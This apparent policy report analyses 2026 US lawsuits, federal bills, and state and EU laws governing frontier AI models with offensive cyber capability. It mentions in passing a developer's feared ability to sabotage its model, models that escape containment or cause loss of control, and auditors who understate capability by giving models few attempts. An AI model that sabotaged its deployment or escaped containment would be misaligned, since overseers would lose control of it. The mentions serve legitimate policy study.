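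| Anthropic v. Department of War | Federal district court, Northern California | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its views | Anthropic won on August 27 |
| Anthropic v. Department of War | Federal appeals court, Washington | A second Pentagon designation was unlawful | Anthropic lost 2–1 on September 25 and asked for a rehearing |
| Public Citizen and others v. OpenAI and others | A court in San Francisco | Building the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | Filed November 12 |

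### A customer challenges the export order

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, sells lawyers drafting and case-management software that depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate (cancel) the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. Its lawyers argue that no export category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. They also rely on the sanctions statute's protection for "informational materials", as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

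A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means the plaintiff has suffered a real injury, the defendant caused it, and a ruling would probably help. Legion's injury is fairly clear, since it claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Causation is more open to argument, because Commerce told Anthropic to exclude foreigners and Anthropic then cut off everyone. Legion replies that Anthropic "took no independent action" and was obeying a command. That is a good answer, because courts accept an injury inflicted through a third party if the government left that party little choice. Legion's position is weaker on Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

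The bigger obstacle is mootness, the rule that a court can't decide a dispute that no longer exists. Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued, and Fable went back on sale the next day, so there is no order left to cancel. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Legion filed, has dismissed a traveller's suit as moot after officials restored his Global Entry credentials, which let him pass through airports faster. The government has also argued mootness in an export case brought by Defense Distributed, which fought controls on computer files for 3-D printed guns. The company asked a Texas judge for an injunction in May 2021. Before the judge ruled, officials argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files under its arms-export rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense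 Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

Legion could try two exceptions. One applies when a defendant voluntarily stops the disputed conduct but remains free to resume it. The Supreme Court applied this exception to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where officials had taken a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit. Legion can point out that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement and that Kessler treated the episode as a warning to other developers. The government can answer that it lifted the controls because Anthropic made commitments, and that it had no need to avoid a suit from a small customer.

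The other exception is for disputes that end too quickly for a court to resolve and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is certainly too little time for a court. Legion would find it harder to show that it would be hurt again, because the next letter might go to a developer whose models it doesn't use. Legion has a respectable argument that the case should continue, but the court seems more likely to dismiss it without answering the export question.

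Even a live case might not settle whether Commerce is reading "export" correctly. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. Legion can still argue that Commerce acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, but that is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington required a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted to show a violation of a clear and mandatory statutory limit, and the company failed. A judge could therefore doubt Commerce's reading of "export" but still reject Legion's claim because the reading was not plainly wrong.

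If Legion won on that point, Commerce would find it much harder to enforce a capability rating by ordering a hosted service to exclude foreigners, unless Congress gave it that power. It could still control the weights. The remedy might also be narrow, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to limit most injunctions to the parties who sued. If Commerce won, it could send similar letters to other developers without rating their models first, because Legion's main argument does not depend on how well a model can hack. If the case were dismissed as moot, the next developer that received a letter would be as unsure of its rights as Anthropic was.

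Anthropic was the party best placed to get a ruling. Lutnick addressed the order to it, so it would have had fewer problems with standing, and it was already suing the Pentagon, so it wasn't afraid of litigation. But it had good reasons not to ask for a ruling, because it got its models back in eighteen days by negotiating, faster than most lawsuits, and it told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution.

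### A request for the secret framework

Standing is much simpler under the Freedom of Information Act, because anyone who requests a federal record and doesn't get it can sue. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked for the White House's AI framework on August 7 and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS.

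Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes two claims: that the agencies failed to speed up the request and that they failed to hand over the records. The group argued that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks, as developers release new models under rules the public can't see. It also asked the judge to set a September 30 deadline for the records and for a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld document and gives the legal reason for withholding it.

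In mid-September, the group narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30, the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's index.

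| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

These descriptions are limited evidence of how officials rate models. The messages reportedly list partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so officials seem to have applied that label to at least one model. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks. The government also says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. That would favour organisations that already buy from the largest developers.

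Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified for national security. Claiming it for the framework is surprising, because in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private while accepting that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then. The 2009 executive order on classification lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it, but they must consider each document separately, under the direction of senior officials. A judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework and when.

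Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields technical information about threats and defences that companies share with it. That description does not easily fit a framework written by officials or a customer list. In a 2025 case on intelligence records, the judge could assess both exemptions by asking whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). The 2015 act protects a different kind of information, so here a judge would have to examine the two claims separately.

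Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. It is a plausible reason to withhold the names of customers that have not disclosed their access, but a weak reason to withhold the name of any partner that has announced its access.

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that fall under a legal privilege, such as legal advice or discussion before a decision. The draft executive order fits this exemption well. The framework does not if it was as finished as the White House said on August 3. Officials also went over it with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia the next day. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge of the same court ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it so widely. The government could reply that the framework was still a draft when the companies saw it, as Forlini reported.

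The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each piece of text, but it has to prove that the exemption applies. Judges review the refusal afresh and read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another records dispute. The judge could read all seven pages of the framework in private, order its release with sensitive passages blacked out, or demand a better index. The judge could also order another search, since the index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. On Exemption 1, however, judges usually accept a detailed and plausible statement from an official. A redacted framework therefore seems to be the most Protect Democracy can hope for.

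A start-up might still learn from a redacted version of the framework how officials define a covered model, which office reviews it and whether there is any way to object. But it wouldn't learn the threshold, because Protect Democracy explicitly excluded the classified tests and the scores that trigger coverage from its request. If the government wins, outsiders will know only that the framework exists, is seven pages long and has a title. Neither result would force officials to change the framework or follow it.

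### Two rulings on the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic had refused to lift two restrictions on its model's use, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of Americans, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, relied on two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

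The California case concerns 10 U.S.C. 3252 (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the designation temporarily, and at a hearing on July 30 she called the government's position "really troubling" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic, describing the government's record as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company and lacked "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She held that neither the statute nor the Constitution allowed officials to punish Anthropic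 for criticising the administration.

But Anthropic lost the Washington case, under 41 U.S.C. 4713. On April 8 the appeals court refused to pause the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On September 25 the court denied Anthropic's petitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

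The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company filed the request on October 13. Full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations. The Washington court also has no authority over Lin, whose decisions go to a separate appeals court.

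In both cases, the judges considered whether the Pentagon could trust a supplier that might limit or alter its product, not whether the model could carry out cyberattacks. The same question would arise for a model with no hacking ability if soldiers used it to plan supply routes. And a trustworthy supplier could still sell a model that any criminal could use to break into a hospital's network. The Pentagon was also acting as a customer, and a customer normally has more freedom to choose its suppliers than a regulator has to stop a company selling to other people.

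The Washington ruling still gives some idea of how judges might treat a capability rating. If the NSA found that a model could break into hardened networks, most judges would hesitate to replace that finding with their own, especially if the evidence was classified. They would be less willing to let an agency decide how far its own powers extend. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have interpreted statutes for themselves in most agency cases, though a plaintiff like Legion benefits less from that change because of the demanding standard for export cases.

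Lin's ruling suggests that judicial deference has a limit when the evidence is thin and officials have openly attacked the company. If officials restricted a model a week after its developer criticised the president, they could defend the restriction much more easily with a dated test report and results showing that they had treated similar models the same way. The August decision therefore gives agencies a practical reason to measure capability before they act, though Lin didn't order them to.

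If the full appeals court took the case and ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon would need better reasons for excluding a supplier, but no model would get a different cyber rating. If the September ruling stands, agencies may be more confident about restricting a company based on a security judgment alone, including one about cyber risk.

### A suit to stop the most advanced models

The newest case is against AI companies, not the government. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

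The main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation such as a nonprofit can meet this requirement if it had to spend staff time responding to the practice. A court can then order the defendant to stop the practice.

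Showing that development is "unfair" will be difficult. The executives' warnings help show that the companies know about the danger, but a business can know that its product is risky and still sell it lawfully. The companies will probably also argue that a judge shouldn't make national technology policy. California courts sometimes decline these cases when the remedy would require them to do a regulator's job, and halting the work of five of the world's largest AI developers seems a strong example of such a remedy.

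Of the four disputes, this is the only one in which a judge might have to write a capability threshold. An injunction must state clearly what the defendants may not do, and "the most advanced models" is too vague for an engineer to follow. The judge would need a line based on computing power, test scores or a list of dangerous abilities, and someone to check it. Cyber capability might be only part of that line, or left out entirely, because the plaintiffs are concerned about much more than hacking. The threshold would bind only the companies in the case, not their competitors.

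The suit will not affect the federal framework whichever side wins, and if it fails, the companies' legal duties will not change either. An early ruling that lets the case proceed might matter more than the final result, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents, perhaps including the companies' own tests of their models.

### What section 5(c) leaves open

No developer has publicly challenged a designation under the June order, and section 5(c) would make it hard to do so directly. Suppose the NSA director skipped the required consultation with the National Cyber Director when designating a model. The developer couldn't sue on the ground that the director had violated the order, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The clause changes little, since courts are usually reluctant to enforce executive orders for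 private parties even without one.

In August 2026, the Supreme Court made it look even harder to challenge the order as a whole. It dismissed, 6–3, a suit by states against presidential directives on postal ballots because the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*). Section 3 of the June order also instructs only officials, so a developer would probably have to wait until an agency used the order against it before it could sue.

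Section 5(c) can't remove rights that come from a statute or the Constitution, however. The developer's options depend on what officials do.

| What officials do | Possible legal ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a model | Administrative Procedure Act | The designation alone has no legal consequence |
| Restrict it by export letter | Commerce exceeded its powers; retaliation for protected speech | A very high standard for the first claim; proof of motive for the second |
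| Stop buying from the developer | Procurement law; retaliation | Deference on security, as in the Washington ruling |
| Refuse to disclose the rules | Freedom of Information Act | The exemptions |

In the situation in the first row, a developer could have trouble challenging a secret designation in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court normally reviews only a final decision with legal effects. The developer might lose customers if word of the designation got out, but a judge could still find that it had no legal effect. If Commerce then sent an export letter because of the designation, the company would have a concrete action to challenge, but that action would fall under export law, where the act doesn't apply.

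A retaliation claim is probably the most promising route, because it comes from the First Amendment and Anthropic has already won one. It would help only a developer that could show officials were punishing it for something it had said, so a company that had kept quiet could not use it to challenge a wrong rating.

A developer whose case survived these obstacles could still learn a good deal about its rating. The government would have to give the judge its reasons, and judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. The judge might then learn that the NSA had tested an old version of the model, or had never compared it with a rival's model. The developer might see only a redacted summary, but an independent judge would have read evidence that the June order lets officials withhold.

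## What legislation would add

Congress could write a standard for future restrictions on models, which judges rarely do when they cancel an existing one. By early December 2026, Congress had several bills and drafts on advanced AI before it but had passed none. Most would require large developers to assess their models and let someone else check the assessments, and some would let officials block a release. The bills and drafts mostly leave open how good at hacking a model must be before these provisions apply.

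### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, two days after Trump signed the June order. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to plan for a new model's risks before releasing it and report serious safety incidents. CAISI would also license outside auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

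On July 23 a more focused version became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the leading bill on advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, with sensitive passages removed, and the biggest would also need an audit from a licensed organisation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Trahan announced a revised version on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is still in talks about the revision but has not formally joined.

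In the first days of December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three newest proposals.

Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm.

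| Proposal | Models covered | Danger named | Who tests | Who can stop a release, and on what proof | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Those of large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Relies on plans, reports and audits | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July; revised in November) | Frontier models, with more duties for bigger developers | Catastrophic risk | Licensed auditors | A Commerce regulator, if a model is dangerous (November version) | July: overrides state frontier laws. November: keeps stronger ones |
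| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Whatever the government's safety standards cover | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act (introduced December) | The most advanced models | Dangers from frontier development | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Keeps stronger laws |
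| Anthropic's draft (October) | Frontier developers' models | Bioweapons, loss of control, cyberattacks | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce shows imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides state frontier laws |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures for frontier laboratories in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is closer to Amodei's June essay, which, as quoted by Rozenshtein, called for a power to block models that outside assessors found to pose "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism.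 Anthropic's October draft was narrower than either essay.

The Senate has moved more slowly. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block some releases and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats. If the final text followed that description, it might not cover a model whose only dangerous ability was breaking into computers.

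By late September those talks had stopped. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released principles that give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

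Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and must then be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. But a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as opposed to regulation.

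### How the bills would work on a capable model

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ more on what happens after an unclear test result than on who does the testing. Suppose a developer finishes a model that can take over a well-defended company network, and nobody has yet misused it. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before release, so an unclear result would delay the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would go on sale unless Commerce persuaded a judge to stop it, so an unclear result would tend to lead to release.

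Commerce would struggle to meet Anthropic's standard with a capability test alone. A test can show that the model gets through the network in 12 of 12 runs, but not that an attacker is about to use it or how much the attack would cost. If criminals used the model against 200 hospitals and each lost $4 million, the $800 million total would be below the standard's dollar threshold, so the attack would qualify only if more than 50 people died or were seriously hurt. An official rating could support Commerce's case, but the judge would mostly be weighing a forecast of whether an attack was coming and how much harm it would do.

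The judge would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The draft requires the judge to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. That omission probably matters less than Calvin suggests, because the judge would already have found a risk of mass injury or enormous damage. The requirement that the risk be imminent is the bigger obstacle to blocking a model.

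Anthropic's draft would bar any agency or official from suspending a model without going to court. That would have ruled out the June export letter, at least in the form Lutnick used, and would address the complaint that officials acted without a standard. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. Both readings are plausible, because Anthropic lost its two best models for eighteen days and has an obvious interest in a high bar, but so does anyone who depends on those models.

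The draft is weaker on evaluators, because nobody would check their methods. They would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In cyber testing, an auditor could easily cut costs and still honestly report a low score by giving the model few attempts and a small computing budget.

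The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, which helps only if the licence specifies how much effort they must put into testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would not choose their own testers. These evaluators would also see models before internal use, early enough to look for dangers like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that the developers want to hire.

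An Anthropic spokesperson defended its draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim thinks the bill is much too weak but prefers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to those of the July FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state law and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

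David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked Amodei's November plan from the other side as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The October draft partly supports that charge, since a leading developer wrote easy terms for its own auditors. The November outline fits it less well, because a mandatory wait before using a stronger model would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

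Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would answer Sacks by pointing to its size limits. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says it focuses on a "handful of companies". The limits protect start-ups from the cost of an audit, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model would be in a cyberattack. A small firm could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, retrain the model for attacks and sell the result. If the firm counted as a frontier developer at all, the July bill might require it to publish a report for substantially modifying a frontier model, but it would be far too small to need an audit.

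The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues point out, is how late most of it would take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months (2 to the power of 18/4.7). Even if progress slowed a great deal, rules that named particular tests would be out of date by the time they took effect. The bill avoids part of this problem by letting the government set standards later.

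### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network without receiving a copy. The bill deals with the weakest point in Lutnick's June letter. Its supporters mostly had chips in mind, because a Chinese company that can't buy advanced processors can rent time on them in another country.

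The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The current version has no reported Senate vote and will lapse in January like the others. BIS has dealt with part of the problem through its November rule on foreign data centres.

Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software services. If Commerce already had that power, the House would have had less reason to vote for the bill. The vote is fair evidence of what lawmakers believed but weak evidence of what the 2018 export statute means. Only one chamber has acted, members sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and the Supreme Court has warned that a later Congress's views are a "hazardous basis" for interpreting an earlier law. BIS's published advice that remote use alone is not an export is better evidence against the June letter.

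The November regulation doesn't settle the question either. It concerns data centres abroad that hold advanced chips, which are physical equipment that export law can control. There is no such equipment to control when a Canadian asks Fable a question.

The bill would make a repeat of June easier to defend in court, but it would not create a capability rating or require officials to say how dangerous a model must be before they can restrict it. The bill covers *controlled* technology, and the export list has had no category for model weights since November. Commerce would first have to add one or send a company another letter. Senators who also want a capability standard would have to add it to the bill.

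### What states and the European Union already require

Some developers already have legal duties on cyber risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's plan for complying with it covers cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The EU AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

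| Law | What the developer must do | Who sets the level of cyber capability that matters | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The developer | Seek penalties; a new state office oversees developers |
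| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | The developer, under the code of practice | Evaluate the model, fine the developer, and restrict or withdraw the model |

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and California can penalise it for breaking its published framework. The developer can still change that framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. California therefore enforces OpenAI's own definition of "Critical" but doesn't decide whether Astra meets it.

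The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds that Anthropic later copied. A cyberattack counts when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a gang that uses a model as an assistant and checks each step may not count, even if it does the same damage.

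The European Union comes closest to an official designation. The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The designation covers a model's general capabilities and doesn't rate its hacking ability, so a model that excels at writing and one that can take over networks could have the same status.

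The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply, lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories define their own risk tiers, decide which are acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. European officials may therefore know a good deal about a model's cyber ability, but the public gets much less information. A hospital comparing two models, for example, can't look up an official result.

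Requiring companies to test their models and report the results would still be useful, because companies couldn't choose to remain ignorant of what their models can do. Officials could also use the results to develop a rating. But two developers can both comply with SB 53 and the AI Act while using tests, budgets and thresholds that aren't comparable.

### Should federal law override these laws?

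The fiercest argument over the House bills has been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

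The July bill had a narrower clause aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed that change and the stronger audits in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, objects that the sponsors also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a hidden danger to the government.

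In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The December bills move towards that position, since none overrides stronger state laws. The main House draft six months earlier would have suspended such laws for three years.

The sponsors of the July bill wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which is a fairly weak argument when applied to reporting duties. California, New York and the EU all ask for a safety framework and incident reports, and a developer can reuse most of one document for the others. Replacing working state laws with a federal statute that may need years of rulemaking would also be risky. Purser's criticism of Anthropic's draft is persuasive on this point, because the draft would displace state rules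 while denying Commerce any power to set standards later.

Uniformity is especially important for a capability rating. If California required identity checks for models that solve 60% of one set of tasks and New York chose 50% of another set, a company serving both states would have to follow the stricter result for each new model. States also can't normally see the NSA's classified results, and a model offered online can be used across state lines. Congress could reasonably reserve the official cyber rating for the federal government and leave states free to demand reports, protect whistleblowers and punish broken promises. But if it did so before a federal rating existed, neither the states nor the federal government would be rating these models.

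### What could happen without Congress

The administration could close much of the gap in the rules without a new statute, starting with the seven-page framework it already has. It could publish the definition of a covered model, the general test method, and the consequences of a result. The NSA director could offer a developer a retest with new tasks. Commerce could state which CAISI findings would justify an export letter, and BIS could propose a new export category for model weights, defined by cyber capability, and invite public comment.

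Officials can also test any model that is on sale or free to download, including Chinese ones, and publish a rating. That would need money and staff more than legal power. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear what resources the testing will have. Officials can redirect some existing money, but only Congress can provide new funding like the $100 million a year in the June draft.

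The government can achieve a little more by pressing developers to act voluntarily. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Fining a developer for missing the deadline would still require authority under an existing law.

Officials would need new legislation to reliably make a developer hand over an unreleased model. The nearest precedent is Biden's reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act. Officials would also need legislation to reliably stop a release to Americans, because export law covers transfers to foreigners. Congress could settle whether remote use counts as an export and give developers an ordinary court appeal, which they lack in export cases. Overriding state law would require a federal statute or a regulation that a statute clearly allows.

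Open-weight models are the hardest case for legislation too. Congress could require a test before an American company publishes weights, but publishing code and data is partly a form of speech, so the company would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment. The law also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

A statute would also outlast the administration that carries it out, whereas an official can publish a threshold and withdraw it a month later. Congress could require a public rating and a way to appeal it, while letting the testers choose the tasks and passing scores.

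## How to judge whether a policy is forming

Congress has not passed a standard, so outsiders have to judge from letters, announcements, budgets and lawsuits whether the government has a policy on models that can carry out cyberattacks. If it has a policy rather than a series of separate decisions, people can predict how it will treat the next model from how it treated the last one. A start-up could then plan a launch date, and a hospital could build its defences around a model with less fear of suddenly losing it.

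### Six tests

A policy needs a stated standard for what counts as "too dangerous," because otherwise the answer depends on the current opinion of the official in charge. The standard is clear enough if a developer can use its own test results to make a reasonable guess about whether its model meets it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the hacking tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

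A policy also needs a named decision-maker. Several offices can share the work, but one has to be responsible for the result, and there has to be a rule for what happens when they disagree, as the NSA and CAISI might.

The third test is whether an official text states what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold, and for how long. Otherwise, companies can't plan for the consequences, and officials can decide them after seeing whose model has crossed the threshold.

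Equal use means that officials treat two models with similar results alike, whoever made them, or explain the difference. Judging this takes at least two comparable cases, so a new policy cannot meet the test immediately. BIS left the Diffusion Rule on the books for eighteen months without enforcing it, which shows why observers have to judge how a rule is used separately from its text. Secrecy makes equal use especially hard to check. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. There is no sign that this has happened, but an outsider could not find out if it had.

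A developer must also be able to appeal a decision to someone other than the official who made it, see the evidence, and get an answer while it is still useful. A retest within ten days would meet this standard, but a lawsuit that ends after the model is obsolete would not.

Finally, somebody has to build the tests, run them on each new model and answer objections. That takes funding that lasts more than a year and staff who know how to break into computers. Without both, a rule may still frighten companies, but officials will apply it only when they happen to notice a model.

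### The four federal steps, scored

The table applies the six tests to the main federal steps of 2026. "Can't tell" is a separate verdict from "fails" because officials may have settled a point in private.

| Test | June executive order | June export letter | August framework | September commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Partly: cyber capability counts, but the threshold is secret | Fails: no standard given | Can't tell: press accounts give only vague terms | Fails: no level of capability |
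| Named decision-maker | Passes: the NSA director | Passes: the commerce secretary | Can't tell: several offices take part | Partly: company boards, with a federal overseer promised |
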